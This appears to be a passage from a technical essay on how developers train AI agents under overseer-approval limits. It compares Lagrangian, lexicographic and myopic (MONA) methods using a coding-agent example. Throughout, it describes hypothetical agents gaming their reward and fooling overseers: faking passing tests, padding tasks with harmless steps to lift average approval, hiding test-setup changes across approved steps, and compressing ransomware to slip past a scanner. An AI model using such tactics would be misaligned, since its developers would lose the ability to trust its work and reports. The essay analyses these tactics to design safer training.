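Violations during training matter most for physical robots, which can damage themselves while they learn, and this concern shaped the early algorithms. Constrained Policy Optimization, which Joshua Achiam and colleagues introduced in 2017, is designed to keep every intermediate policy close to the limit. It uses a bound on how much the returns of two nearby policies can differ, and it projects each update back towards the permitted region, which requires a slow search. RCPO, a simpler method from 2018, subtracts the multiplier times a penalty from the reward at each step. When Tessler and colleagues tested it on six simulated robots with a 25% limit on average torque, the final averages ranged from 15.2% to 26.7%, so the method got near the limit but did not reliably meet it.

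Simple Lagrangian methods then matched or beat Constrained Policy Optimization on Safety Gym, a set of tasks in which simulated robots must reach goals while avoiding hazards. Achiam himself later worked on the simpler approach. In *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) tried to fix its main fault, the multiplier's tendency to overshoot.

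The overshoot happens because the multiplier is a running total of past violations, an approach engineers call integral control. Suppose approval climbs from 0.60 to 0.70 and then to the limit of 0.80. The shortfalls are 0.20, 0.10 and 0, so their running total goes from 0.20 to 0.30 and stays there. The multiplier is at its highest when approval reaches the limit, and it starts to fall only once approval exceeds the limit. By then the agent is more cautious than it needs to be. The multiplier keeps falling while approval stays above the limit, until it is too low and the agent breaks the limit again.

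Stooke and colleagues add two terms that engineers have long used to steady such systems, giving proportional-integral-derivative (PID) control. In terms of approval, their rule is

$$\lambda_k = \max\bigl(0,\; K_P\,\Delta_k + K_I\,I_k + K_D\,D_k\bigr)$$

where $\Delta_k = c - \hat{A}_k$ is the current shortfall, $I_k$ is the running total of shortfalls (never below zero), and $D_k$ is the latest fall in approval, or zero if approval rose. With $K_I = 0.5$ and the other two settings at zero, the multiplier in the example goes 0.10, 0.15, 0.15. With $K_P = 1$ as well, it goes 0.30, 0.25, 0.15. The pressure is now strongest when the violation is largest and eases off as approval nears the limit. The derivative term acts before any violation. If approval drops from 0.90 to 0.82, $D_k$ is 0.08 and adds to the multiplier, although the policy still meets the limit.

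With the plain update, Stooke and colleagues saw oscillation or slow-settling overshoot in most of the Safety Gym tasks they tried. The proportional term damped both while keeping rewards high. Making the plain multiplier update faster also removed the oscillation, but the multiplier swung between extremes and the robots got less reward. Stooke and colleagues also divide the combined reward by $1 + \lambda$, so that a large multiplier changes the balance between the two signals without making each update larger.

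Damping doesn't always help. Spoor and colleagues compared the two kinds of update on eight tasks and found neither consistently better. On one navigation task with a cost limit of 10, the plain update produced an average cost of 9.06 and the PID update 27.47. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, blame PID's sensitivity to its three settings. Their alternative starts with the limit at the agent's current cost and tightens it smoothly towards the real limit. It also estimates and cancels changes in cost that the multiplier didn't cause. On standard benchmarks it cut the rate of violations by up to 74%.

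Damping also helps an agent that can't randomise. Ramirez and colleagues note that proportional-integral control is equivalent to adding a squared penalty for violations, and that a large enough penalty lets training converge to solutions that no fixed weight can reach. In the coding example, if the developer subtracts five times the squared shortfall from outcome reward, the hack's score falls by 0.80 to 0.20. Careful keeps its 0.50 and plain its 0.60, so plain scores highest.

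### What an average limit of 0.80 allows

When the agent can choose a policy at random for each task, however, the mixture of careful and hack again beats plain. If the agent is careful with probability $p$, the mixture's approval is $0.95p + 0.40(1 - p)$, which reaches the limit of 0.80 at $p = 0.40/0.55$, or about 73%. The mixture then has an outcome reward of 0.636, the highest of any choice that meets the limit, but a true value of only 0.364.

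So a perfect constrained algorithm with a seemingly strict limit returns an agent that cheats on more than a quarter of its work and would still pass an audit of that limit.

The limit fails here because it applies to the average over all tasks. Each careful task has 0.15 more approval than necessary and each hack has 0.40 too little, so the surplus of 1.2 from eight careful tasks exactly offsets three hacks. Ramirez and colleagues object to weights because weights let a model trade a requirement against performance, and an average limit permits the same trade between tasks. Spoor and colleagues note that safety requirements typically saturate: once a system meets the threshold, further improvement doesn't make it any safer. An average limit nevertheless lets further improvement on one task offset a violation on another.

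The average limit still has an advantage over a fixed weight, because a developer who sets the limit slightly wrong gets only slightly more or less hacking than intended. As the limit rises from 0.40 to 0.95, the share of hacked tasks falls steadily, by 1.8 percentage points for each 0.01. With a fixed weight, the best policy switches from hacking every task to hacking none as the weight on approval passes 0.909. But in this example, the limit eliminates hacking only at 0.95, where the agent is careful on every task.

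*On constrained Markov decision processes* (1996) describes a related problem. Limits on expected frequencies can break Bellman's principle of optimality, even when there is only one optimal policy. This principle holds for ordinary decision problems and says that, whatever has happened so far, the rest of an optimal plan is also the best plan from that point on. The mixture helps explain why limits can break it. Once the coin has come up for the hack, the agent's conduct on that task is far below the limit, and is justified by the careful work the agent would have done if the coin had landed the other way. The paper shows that limits on each actual run don't have this problem.

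### Limits on tasks, steps and probabilities

A developer can apply the limit to units smaller than the whole workload. Suppose that each policy's average approval is the same on every task. Every step of the hack scores 0.40, the plain policy's steps alternate between 0.70 and 0.90, and every step of the careful policy scores 0.95. The agent picks one policy per task and may pick at random.

| Limit | Best choice | Outcome reward | True value |
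|---|---|---|---|
| Average over all tasks at least 0.80 | Careful 73%, hack 27% | 0.636 | 0.364 |
| At least 0.80 on nine tasks in ten | Plain 90%, hack 10% | 0.640 | 0.540 |
| At least 0.80 on every task | Plain | 0.600 | 0.600 |
| At least 0.80 on every step | Careful | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| At least 0.70 on every step | Plain | 0.600 | 0.600 |

A limit on probability is the easiest of these to add, because it can be written as a limit on an average. The developer scores each task 1 if its approval reaches 0.80 and 0 otherwise, then requires an average score of at least 0.90. The Lagrangian method works as before. Tessler and colleagues trained a simulated Mars rover this way, with limits of 1% and 50% on the chance of crashing into a rock, and the stricter limit produced a longer and safer route. In the coding example, the agent hacks exactly as often as the limit permits. If at most 1% of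 tasks may fall short, true value rises to 0.594.

The score of 0 or 1 ignores how far a task falls short, so an agent that is going to miss the limit anyway has no reason to keep the shortfall small. A developer can prevent this by setting a minimum for the average approval of the worst tenth of tasks. Plain meets a minimum of 0.80. A mixture that includes the hack meets it only if it is almost entirely careful, and then it earns at most 0.514, which is less than plain earns.

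If a policy must reach 0.80 approval on every task, none can meet the requirement with room to spare, because no policy can do better than 100% of tasks. The theorem that guarantees a zero duality gap applies only when some policy has that room, and without it the multiplier may grow indefinitely. A simple substitute is to subtract $k$ times each task's approval shortfall from its outcome reward. The hack earns 0.40 more outcome reward than plain but falls 0.40 short on approval, so any $k$ above 1 selects plain. This brings back a fixed weight, but the developer hardly needs to tune it, since 2 and 200 give the same result.

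Real tasks vary more than these do. Suppose plain averages 0.70 approval on half of its tasks and 0.90 on the other half. A limit of 0.80 per task then rules it out on the harder half. An agent that can tell the halves apart will be careful on the harder half and plain on the easier one, for an outcome reward of 0.55. Lowering the limit to 0.70 would allow plain on both halves and still exclude the hack.

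An agent can also meet a limit on each task's average approval by padding the task. If the hack takes ten steps that score 0.40 each, the agent can add twenty harmless steps that score 1, such as rereading files, and raise the average to 0.80 while still collecting the full outcome reward of 1. This works even when the overseer judges every step correctly. A single serious violation in a long task, such as deleting a failing test, needs no padding because the other steps already keep the average high.

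Limits on each step close both loopholes, but the developer can't reuse the limit they would have set on an average. A limit of 0.80 per step excludes plain, because half of plain's steps score below its average. Any limit above 0.40 and up to 0.70 selects plain. In practice, the developer would look for a limit that allows ordinary clumsy steps and excludes unacceptable ones, but the overseer's scores may not separate the two.

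Step limits are also harder to train with, because each state has its own constraint and each constraint needs its own multiplier. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) explains that a single shared multiplier penalises all states equally, which tends to make the agent too cautious in safe states and leave it unsafe in dangerous ones. Researchers have therefore trained a second neural network that takes a state as input and outputs its multiplier.

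Such networks oscillate even more than a single multiplier does. When training raises the multiplier for a dangerous state, the network also raises it for similar states that are safe. And when the agent stops visiting the dangerous state, the network can forget that the penalty there should be high. Zhang, Yang and colleagues add a squared penalty that responds to violations immediately, and they train the network to predict a target value for each state $x$:

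$$\lambda_{\text{target}}(x) = \max\bigl(0,\; \lambda(x) + \rho\,F(x)\bigr)$$

Here $\rho$ is the strength of the squared penalty. One choice for $F(x)$ is a discounted count of violations from $x$ onwards, which is zero only if there are none. They prove that the multipliers converge under standard assumptions, and in their experiments the method beat earlier ones on both safety and reward. Their theory assumes that the policy always takes the same action in the same state and that each action has only one possible result. This rules out choosing between policies at random, but it also rules out a language model that samples its words at random. For a language-model agent, the state includes the whole transcript, so the multiplier network would have to be another language model that takes the transcript as input.

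If the overseer can score a step before it takes effect, a developer can enforce the limit without a multiplier. The software runs the step if it scores high enough, and otherwise asks the agent for another. Ramirez and colleagues recommend enforcing constraints directly like this wherever the structure of a problem permits it. However, an agent could pass every check and still reach a state with no acceptable next step, such as a half-converted database where the overseer would give low scores to both continuing and reverting. Checking one step at a time can't prevent this, but a count like $F$ can help because it is already positive at the earlier steps that lead to the dead end.

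## The case for putting approval strictly first

An approval limit only works if some policy can meet it. In the coding example, a developer who hasn't trained an agent yet may not know that 0.96 is the highest approval available. Strict priority doesn't require this knowledge, because training raises approval as high as it can.

Strict priority ranks $\pi_1$ above $\pi_2$ if $A(\pi_1) > A(\pi_2)$, or if $A(\pi_1) = A(\pi_2)$ and $R(\pi_1) > R(\pi_2)$. A policy is lexicographically optimal if no other policy ranks above it.

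Strict priority makes the size of an error in outcome reward irrelevant. Suppose a bug in the test software gives the hack a reward of 100 instead of 1. A weighted sum would need a weight above 181 on approval to prefer the careful policy. An agent required to average at least 0.80 approval would still fake more than a quarter of its tasks. Under strict priority, the hack still loses, because its approval is 0.40 and the timid policy's is 0.96.

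Strict priority also adjusts the standard to the task, because it requires the highest approval achievable on each one. On a tangled old program, even the best agent might confuse a reviewer and get an approval score of no more than 0.70, while 0.96 is possible on a clean program. A fixed minimum of 0.80 would be impossible to meet on the old program and rather loose on the clean one.

### Leibniz's ass

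The idea is older than modern reinforcement learning. Mitten and Sobel worked out a version in the 1970s called ordinal dynamic programming, according to *Multiobjective MDPs with Conditional Lexicographic Reward Preferences* (Wray and colleagues, 2015). *Multi-Criteria Reinforcement Learning* (Gábor, Kalmár and Szepesvári, 1998) extended it to agents that learn from rewards.

Gábor and colleagues use the running example of a donkey that stands midway between two plates of food. If it walks to one plate, a thief may take the other. The donkey can't bear to lose either, so it stays put and starves. They would have the donkey eat enough to stay alive and, subject to that, lose as few plates as possible. They compare policies first by the amount eaten, capped at the level needed for survival. All policies that keep the donkey alive then tie, and the number of stolen plates decides among them.

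The cap is there to give the main problem several solutions, because a lower-ranked criterion has no effect when there is only one. Without the cap, one extra mouthful would outrank any number of stolen plates. But the cap is a minimum level that somebody has to choose, so this founding example of lexicographic reinforcement learning is closer to an approval limit than to strict priority.

Gábor and colleagues also described how an agent can act on such a ranking. In each situation, it keeps the available actions that are best on the first criterion, then narrows these to the ones that are best on the second, and so on down the list.

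### Filtering actions by value

Skalse, Hammond and colleagues (2022), in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, turned this procedure into a family of learning algorithms with convergence proofs. The algorithms in one branch learn action values. For approval, the action value $Q_A(s,a)$ is the total approval the agent can expect if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then acts as well as it can. The agent keeps every action whose value is within a tolerance $\tau$ of the best:

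$$\mathcal{A}_\tau(s) = \{\,a : Q_A(s,a) \ge \max_{a'} Q_A(s,a') - \tau\,\}$$

It then takes the action in this set with the highest expected outcome reward, $Q_R(s,a)$. Suppose three possible edits have approval values of 9.50, 9.48 and 9.10, and outcome values of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9. With $\tau = 0.05$, the filter removes the third edit, and the agent makes the second. The agent learns $Q_R$ under the assumption that its later actions will also pass the filter. Otherwise an action could get a high $Q_R$ because it leads to a shortcut that the filter would block.

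The tolerance is there because learned values are never exact. If two actions are truly equal in approval, their estimates will still differ slightly, and with $\tau = 0$, as in the 1998 algorithm, this accidental difference would determine which action the agent chooses. The convergence theorem therefore requires $\tau$ to be above zero but smaller than the smallest real difference between action values. A tolerance in this range lets the agent ignore estimation errors without giving up any real approval.

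That range depends on the true values, which a developer doesn't know before training. A larger tolerance puts the algorithm outside the theorem, but Skalse, Hammond and colleagues also bound how much approval it can lose. Each action gives up at most $\tau$ compared with the best action available at that point. With a discount of $\gamma$, the total loss is at most

$$\tau + \gamma\tau + \gamma^2\tau + \dots = \frac{\tau}{1-\gamma}.$$

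With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\tau = 0.05$, the agent can lose up to 5 points of total approval. If each step scores between 0 and 1, the highest possible total is 100, so the loss is at most 0.05 per step on average. That may be acceptable for approval, which the agent collects at every step, but it doesn't protect a signal that arrives only once. If the agent gets a reward of 1 for reaching a goal, it could lose the whole reward and still be within the limit of 5.

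### A weighted sum with moving weights

An agent can only filter actions that it can list and compare. A robot choosing among five moves can do this, but a language model can write an astronomical number of different edits. Skalse, Hammond and colleagues have a second branch of algorithms that adjusts the policy directly, as GRPO does, and needs no such list. With two signals, each update moves the policy's parameters in the direction

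$$(\beta_1 + \lambda\beta_2)\,\nabla A + \beta_2\,\nabla R.$$

The gradient $\nabla A$ is the direction that raises approval fastest, and $\nabla R$ is the same for outcome reward. The step sizes for the two signals are $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$. The multiplier $\lambda$, of the kind used in Lagrangian methods, rises when approval drops more than $\tau$ below the best level found in training.

Dividing by $\beta_2$ turns this into an ordinary weighted sum in which approval has weight $\beta_1/\beta_2 + \lambda$. This weight changes during training rather than being fixed by the developer. The step size for outcome reward shrinks faster than the one for approval, so $\beta_1/\beta_2$ grows, and $\lambda$ adds more weight whenever approval slips. At any moment the agent still trades approval against outcome reward at a finite rate, and approval gets its priority from how that rate changes over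 the whole of training.

### What the experiments found

Skalse, Hammond and colleagues tested both branches on three control problems in which keeping a safety cost low took priority over earning reward. They set the tolerance by hand for each problem.

In CartSafe, a cart balances a pole and is penalised when it leaves a safe region. The lexicographic agents learned fairly safe behaviour, and the one that adjusted its policy directly also earned good rewards. In GridNav, the agent must cross a large grid to reach a goal while avoiding unsafe squares. The lexicographic agent that filtered actions was the safest, but it earned no reward. In Intersection, a car has to cross dense traffic, and no agent got its penalties much below those of random driving. The lexicographic agent that adjusted its policy directly still learned to reach its destination more often.

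The GridNav agent behaved like the timid coding policy because its first priority was avoiding trouble, and the easiest way to do that was to make little progress on the task. Strict priority doesn't have to produce this, since the other lexicographic agent was also quite safe in GridNav and earned much more. The Intersection result favours strict priority over a limit. If no policy can meet a limit, its multiplier may rise until outcome reward has almost no influence, whereas the lexicographic agent was judged against the level of safety it could reach and kept learning the task.

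All three are small control problems with few actions, a long way from a language model editing software.

### Tolerances that permit endless delay

A developer who wants a useful amount of slack needs a larger tolerance than the convergence theorem allows. Tercan and Prabhu (2024), in *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning*, studied what goes wrong with action filtering in that case. They examined thresholded lexicographic Q-learning, the family of methods descended from the 1998 paper, on mazes where the first priority is to reach a goal and the second is to avoid penalty tiles.

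In a simple case like theirs, the goal is two moves away across a penalty tile, or four moves away by a clean detour. If reaching the goal gives a reward of 1 and $\gamma = 0.9$, the direct route is worth 0.9 and the detour is worth $0.9^3 = 0.729$. Allowing the detour requires a tolerance of at least 0.171. But walking into the wall and staying put delays the direct route by one move, which lowers its value to 0.81, a loss of 0.09. Any tolerance that allows the detour also allows the agent to stand still for a move.

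Standing still avoids the penalty tile just as well as the detour does, so the second priority doesn't rule it out. At the next step the agent has the same choice and the same tolerance again. It can wait forever, because each wait is within the tolerance on the assumption that the agent will set off straight afterwards. The bound of $\tau/(1-\gamma)$ allows for this, since here it is 1.71, more than the whole value of reaching the goal.

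A fixed threshold, which counts an action as good enough once its value reaches a set number close to the full reward, fails differently. Discounting keeps every action far from the goal below the threshold, so the agent ignores the penalty tiles and takes the direct route. Without discounting, every action meets the threshold, including those that make no progress toward the goal.

Fixed thresholds cause another problem when approval accumulates during a task. Tercan and Prabhu credit earlier work by Vamplew and others with showing that these methods don't account for reward already received. Suppose a twenty-step task requires a total approval of 16, and the agent has collected 9 after ten steps, so it needs 7 more. The algorithm still requires 16 from the remaining ten steps, which can yield at most 10, so it treats the threshold as unmet and ignores outcome reward.

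### Projecting the gradient

Tercan and Prabhu propose filtering the updates to the policy rather than its actions. While approval is below its threshold, training follows the approval gradient, $\nabla A$. Once approval is high enough, training follows the outcome reward gradient, $\nabla R$, after removing any component that would lower approval. Suppose a policy has two parameters, with $\nabla A = (1, 0)$ and $\nabla R = (-1, 1)$. Following $\nabla R$ directly would reduce the first parameter and therefore lower approval. Removing that component leaves $(0, 1)$. An infinitely small step in this direction raises outcome reward without changing approval.

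Each update has a finite size, so a step that starts out keeping approval level can end up lowering it, just as someone who walks straight ahead along the side of a round hill ends up slightly lower. Tercan and Prabhu therefore require each update to lean towards $\nabla A$ by a chosen angle, so that it aims to raise approval a little. In a test where agents searched a branching tree for a particular fruit, the method failed without this lean.

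The projected updates sometimes solved two mazes that thresholded Q-learning had failed to solve. Seven of ten training runs reached a 90% success rate on one maze, and four of ten did on the other. The mazes were small and the learning algorithm was basic, so the failures may be due more to noisy gradients than to the idea itself.

Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025) object in *LPPG-RL* that both this method and the policy-adjusting method from 2022 need thresholds that suit the scale of the rewards, which takes prior knowledge and repeated tuning. Their version sets the permitted loss to zero by default. Two signals can then pull in exactly opposite directions and leave no permitted update, so each time the algorithm picks a random cut-off in the priority list and ignores everything below it for that update. In the coding example, about half the updates would train on approval alone. In simulated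 navigation on a flat surface, LPPG-RL performed better and more steadily than the two earlier methods.

These updates do enforce the order of priority without a hand-set threshold, but they can't make the order itself less severe.

### What strict priority selects

For the four coding policies, strict priority selects the timid policy, whose approval of 0.96 is the highest in the table, with no ties. Few developers would want that choice, because timid has only 0.01 more approval than careful but 0.40 less outcome reward and, in this example, 0.40 less true value.

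The obvious remedy is to allow some slack, $\delta$. The results depend on whether the agent has to use one policy for every task or can choose at random for each task:

| Slack $\delta$ | Lowest approval that ties | One policy for all tasks | True value | Free to mix policies | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.96 | Timid | 0.10 | Timid | 0.10 |
| 0.01 | 0.95 | Careful | 0.50 | Careful | 0.50 |
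| 0.16 | 0.80 | Plain | 0.60 | Careful 73%, hack 27% | 0.364 |
| 0.56 | 0.40 | Hack | 0 | Hack | 0 |

Strict priority with slack $\delta$ is a constrained problem in which the approval limit is the best attainable approval minus $\delta$. The best attainable approval here is 0.96, so a slack of 0.16 gives the same mixture as an approval limit of 0.80. A developer could solve the problem in two stages, first training for approval alone to find that maximum and then training for outcome reward with a limit of $0.96 - \delta$.

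The remaining difference is how the developer states the requirement. Tercan and Prabhu compare "I need to get there in 30 minutes" with "at most 20% slower than the fastest I could". The relative version always has a solution, and the developer doesn't have to know how long the fastest route takes, though someone still has to choose the 20%.

In the coding example, any slack from 0.01 to just under 0.16 selects the careful policy if the agent can't mix policies. That range is wide, but a developer can't tell from the approval scores where it begins or ends, and one who chose 0.005 to be strict would get the timid policy. If the agent can mix policies, a slack of 0.005 gives half timid and half careful, and a slack of 0.02 already gives the careful policy with a hack on about one task in 55.

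Recent algorithms still use a tolerance parameter. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Stochastic Shortest Path with Mixed Max-Sum Costs* (2025) plans routes by solving for one objective at a time, keeping all actions within a small tolerance $\varepsilon$ of the best at each stage.

### Fine and coarse approval

Slack matters more when the overseer scores finely, because almost any choice then changes expected approval a little. For example, whether the agent runs the tests before or after reading a file might change the chance of an awkward step later by a fraction of a percent. Under strict priority without slack, the agent must choose the order based on that small difference. Outcome reward then has almost no effect on the agent's choices, and the developer might as well train on approval alone.

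Some of these tiny differences will be noise. Suppose approval varies between tasks with a standard deviation of 0.10, and the developer estimates each policy's average from 100 tasks. The estimated gap between timid and careful has a standard error of about 0.014, which is larger than the true gap of 0.01. Careful would get the higher estimate by chance about a quarter of the time.

Suppose the overseer only approves or rejects each step, and approves anything that would have scored at least 0.60. If plain's steps alternate between 0.70 and 0.90 and every step of the hack scores 0.40, then timid, careful and plain all get full approval and the hack gets none. Plain has the highest outcome reward of the three, so strict priority selects it, and it is the best policy in the table. Mixing in the hack doesn't change this result, because using it on even one task in a thousand would bring average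 approval below 1. Strict priority with approve-or-reject judgments therefore does better here than any weight, average limit or amount of slack does with finely graded scores when agents can mix policies.

The outcome now depends on the overseer's approval threshold. At 0.75, the overseer rejects half of plain's steps, and careful wins. At 0.40, the overseer approves every step, so all four policies tie on approval and the hack wins on outcome reward. With coarse approval, the choice among options the overseer approves depends only on outcome reward, so approval does nothing to prevent a multi-step hack whose steps each look fine.

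*What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) describes an agent with a coarse first priority of this type. Each norm violation scores −1 and everything else scores 0. The agent first minimises expected violations, then applies a further criterion about norms that other norms have overridden, and only then considers reward. In a predictable environment, many plans involve no violations, so the agent still has many plans to compare on reward. In an unpredictable environment, averaging over uncertain futures turns the coarse scores for single steps into fine ones. The problem of fine grading then returns, because a plan with 0.002 expected violations outranks a plan with 0.003.

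The stochastic shortest path paper creates ties another way, by making its first objective the worst single cost on a route instead of the sum. For a coding agent, that would mean ranking policies by their lowest-scoring step, so good steps couldn't make up for a terrible one. But once a step has scored 0.60, further steps at 0.60 don't lower the minimum, so the agent has no reason to be more careful than that for the rest of the task.

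### Why no single number captures the ranking

In 1954 the economist Gerard Debreu showed that no single numerical score can reproduce a lexicographic ranking over a continuous range. Over such a range, a developer therefore can't get strict priority from ordinary training by finding one reward that ranks policies in the same order.

Suppose a function $u(a, r)$ gave every pair of approval $a$ and outcome reward $r$ a number, with higher-ranked pairs getting higher numbers. For each level of approval, $u(a, 1)$ must be greater than $u(a, 0)$, which leaves a gap between them. The gaps for two different levels can't overlap, because everything at the higher level ranks above everything at the lower one. Each gap contains a fraction, so every level of approval would have its own fraction. But there are only countably many fractions and uncountably many levels between 0 and 1, so the function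 can't exist.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, proved a related result for reinforcement learning. They showed that a single reward for each state and action can reproduce how a rule combining several rewards ranks all policies only if the rule amounts to a weighted sum. Strict priority isn't a weighted sum, except in degenerate cases such as two rewards that always agree.

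The coding policies show why no weight on approval is large enough to reproduce strict priority. Plain has an approval of 0.800 and an outcome reward of 0.600. A mixture of timid and hack has an approval of 0.801 and an outcome reward of 0.356, so strict priority ranks it above plain. A weighted sum gives the same ranking only if the weight on approval exceeds about 244. If the mixture's approval is 0.8001, the weight has to exceed about 2,430. The gap in approval can be made arbitrarily small, so any weight will rank some pair of policies in the wrong order.

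Still, training only has to produce one policy, and any weight above 40 selects the timid policy, just as strict priority does. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that, for any policy that never randomises and depends only on the current state, some ordinary reward makes that policy optimal. They care about the whole ranking because training in a complex environment rarely finds the best policy, so the reward also has to rank the imperfect ones correctly.

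Calculating the figure of 40 also required knowing the whole table. A fifth policy with an approval of 0.9599 and an outcome reward of 0.20 would raise the required weight to 1,000. At that weight, a random error of 0.01 in an approval score during training shifts the total by 10, while outcome reward can shift it by at most 1. GRPO would reinforce mostly noise, and the agent would learn almost nothing from outcome reward, even among policies that tie on approval.

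### Safety objectives above the task

Large weights are more manageable when the higher-priority scores are coarse. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, relies on this in a proposal for corrigible AI systems, meaning systems that let people correct them or shut them down. The proposal ranks five objectives:

1. deferring to a human before acting
2. keeping the off switch usable
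3. telling the truth
4. avoiding actions that close off future options
5. doing the task

The first of these resembles step approval, although the overseer gives permission instead of a grade. In each round the assistant can act immediately and disable the off switch, shut itself down, or propose an action and wait for the human's decision. Waiting scores +1 on the first objective, and the other two options each score −1.

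Nayebi calls the combination lexicographic, but it is a weighted sum, $\sum_i \alpha_i U_i$, with gaps between the weights. Failing to wait costs $2\alpha_1$. In return, the assistant could gain at most $2\alpha_3$ on truthfulness, which scores +1 or −1, then $\alpha_4$ on the fourth objective, which runs from −1 to 0, and $2B\alpha_5$ on the task, where $B$ is the largest possible size of the task score. Waiting always wins if

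$$\alpha_1 > \alpha_3 + \tfrac{1}{2}\alpha_4 + B\alpha_5.$$

Similar conditions protect truthfulness and the fourth objective. If $B = 1$ and every harmful loss of options scores −0.5 or worse, the weights 10, 7, 6, 5 and 1 satisfy all the conditions. The weights can be this small because the top objective has no fine grades. The fourth objective does, so the weight it needs grows as its penalties shrink. If the mildest loss of options that matters scored only −0.001, $\alpha_4$ would have to be more than 2,000 times $\alpha_5$.

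Nayebi proves that an assistant that maximises this sum in a single round waits for the human, keeps the switch usable, tells the truth and only then pursues the task. If the scores are slightly wrong or the assistant plans slightly badly, the probability of failure is at most proportional to those errors. With the weights above, the bound is 16% if the combined score is off by at most 0.01 and the planning loss is 0.01. Multiplying all the weights by ten wouldn't help, because it would also multiply the effect of any error in the individual scores.

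The paper extends the result to many rounds, but its conditions are much more restrictive than they look. One condition is that a safety margin, which is smaller than $\alpha_4$, must exceed $2\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ times the sum of the weights, with $\alpha_5$ multiplied by $B$. The gaps between the weights make that sum greater than $4.5\,\alpha_4$, so $\gamma$ must be below 0.1, and a reward two rounds away then counts for less than 1% of an immediate one. Larger gaps can't fix this, because they also increase the sum. The bound on failures also grows quickly with the number of rounds. At $\gamma = 0.05$, the multiplier on the errors includes a factor of 21 for two rounds and 421 for three.

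The design might still work over longer horizons, since each safety objective depends only on the current round, and waiting now doesn't usually make it harder to wait later. But the proof covers only a nearly myopic assistant, even though that assistant already ranks the task last.

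## The case for removing long-horizon outcome reward

Nayebi's guarantee for many rounds holds only when later rewards have almost no weight. Farquhar and colleagues make that restriction the main safeguard. They focus less on how a developer trades approval against outcome reward than on how far back in a task training assigns credit for the outcome. When early steps receive that credit, training can reinforce plans that the overseer doesn't understand well enough to judge.

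Farquhar and colleagues explain in a post about their work that an agent can learn foresight in two ways. An overseer can predict that an action will be useful later and score it highly now, or training can credit the action with the sum of the rewards that actually arrive later. The overseer's predictions teach only plans that make sense to the overseer, while later rewards can teach plans that nobody foresaw. The researchers' method, MONA, uses the overseer's predictions but does not credit actions with later rewards.

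### What MONA maximises

In each situation $s_t$, MONA trains the agent to take the action $a_t$ with the highest value of

$$r^I(s_t,a_t) + r^A(s_t,a_t).$$

The first term is the immediate reward. The second is the overseer's approval, an estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. Suppose a coding agent adds a line of logging at step 3, and the tests pass at step 40. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits step 3 with that success. MONA credits it only with its immediate reward, if any, and the overseer's approval at the time. The training software cuts each attempt into single-step episodes, adds the approval to each step's reward and runs the usual update.

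The agent can still outperform its overseer. Suppose approval equals the overseer's own chance of finishing the task after each possible action. An overseer working by habit might choose an edit that leaves a 50% chance, but recognise that a different edit leaves a 60% chance when the agent proposes it. MONA trains the agent to choose the better edit. Farquhar and colleagues prove that an agent trained on this kind of approval earns at least as much reward as the expert whose prospects the approval measures. They also prove that MONA would find the best policy if approval reflected the prospects under perfect play. Both proofs assume that the approval contains no errors.

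### Which parts of the future an action can profit from

The main theorem about MONA concerns control incentives. An agent has a control incentive over a quantity if it could get more reward by controlling that quantity. Tom Everitt and colleagues had earlier shown how to find these incentives using a diagram with an arrow from each quantity to whatever it directly affects. The incentive exists exactly when a path of arrows runs from the agent's action, through the quantity, to a reward that counts towards that action.

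Under ordinary training, the action at step 3 affects the next state and, through it, every later state up to step 40. Each of these states affects a reward used to train the action, so the agent has a control incentive over all of them. Under MONA, the action still affects later states, but it is trained only on its own immediate reward and its own approval. Later states affect neither of these, so the agent has no control incentive over later states or later rewards.

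The agent still has an incentive to influence the approval itself, so it can gain by making an action look better than it is. The theorem also describes what training rewards, which doesn't determine what the agent will do. Farquhar and colleagues concede that each step of a harmful plan might happen to look best to the overseer. A model might also have acquired its own goals and take a step now that commits it to pursuing them later.

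### Hacks made of approved steps

Developers already discourage reward hacking by scoring individual steps, a method known as process supervision. Farquhar and colleagues argue that this isn't enough if training still carries outcome reward back through the whole task, because the agent then learns a process that both looks good to the overseer and earns high outcome reward. Step scores remove the bad strategies that the overseer notices, but outcome reward still reinforces any unnoticed ones that earn more than honest work.

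The MONA paper describes a hypothetical agent that is supposed to make money and discovers ransomware. A scanner catches the malicious code in the agent's outgoing emails, and the developer adds a penalty. Ordinary training might then teach the agent to compress the code so that the scanner misses it. MONA gives the agent no reason to learn this, because compressing the code doesn't make the step look more useful to the overseer.

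Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, reaches a similar conclusion by comparing an agent's expected gains and penalties. If a violation gains $g$, and a monitor catches it with probability $q$ and deducts $P$, the violation raises the agent's expected reward whenever $g > qP$. With a gain of 0.5 and a penalty of 5, the monitor must catch at least one violation in ten to deter violations. But training can make the agent better at evading the monitor, which lowers $q$ until the penalty no longer deters it. Baum concludes that more training can make such an agent less safe.

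These arguments concern scores that a developer adds to an outcome reward, but they also apply to approval limits and strict priority. Suppose the hypothetical coding agent has a fifth policy, called patient. It makes one harmless-looking change to the test setup early and another near the end, and together they make the tests pass without fixing the fault. The overseer scores every step 0.96, so patient has an approval of 0.96. Its outcome reward is 1.00 and its true value is 0.

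| Rule, with one policy for all tasks | Choice without patient | Choice with patient |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum with $w = 2$ | Careful | Patient |
| Approval of at least 0.80 on every task | Plain | Patient |
| Approval of at least 0.80 on every step | Careful | Patient |
| Strict priority without slack | Timid | Patient |

Changing the weight doesn't help, because the patient policy is at least as good as every other policy on both signals. Stricter limits don't help either, since any limit that excludes patient also excludes every other policy. Under strict priority, patient ties with the timid policy on approval and wins on outcome reward, so the hack is still chosen.

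The result improves only a little if the overseer is slightly suspicious and gives patient an approval of 0.94. Strict priority selects timid again, and a limit of 0.80 still selects patient. No weight selects careful any longer, because careful beats patient only at weights above 50 and timid only at weights below 40.

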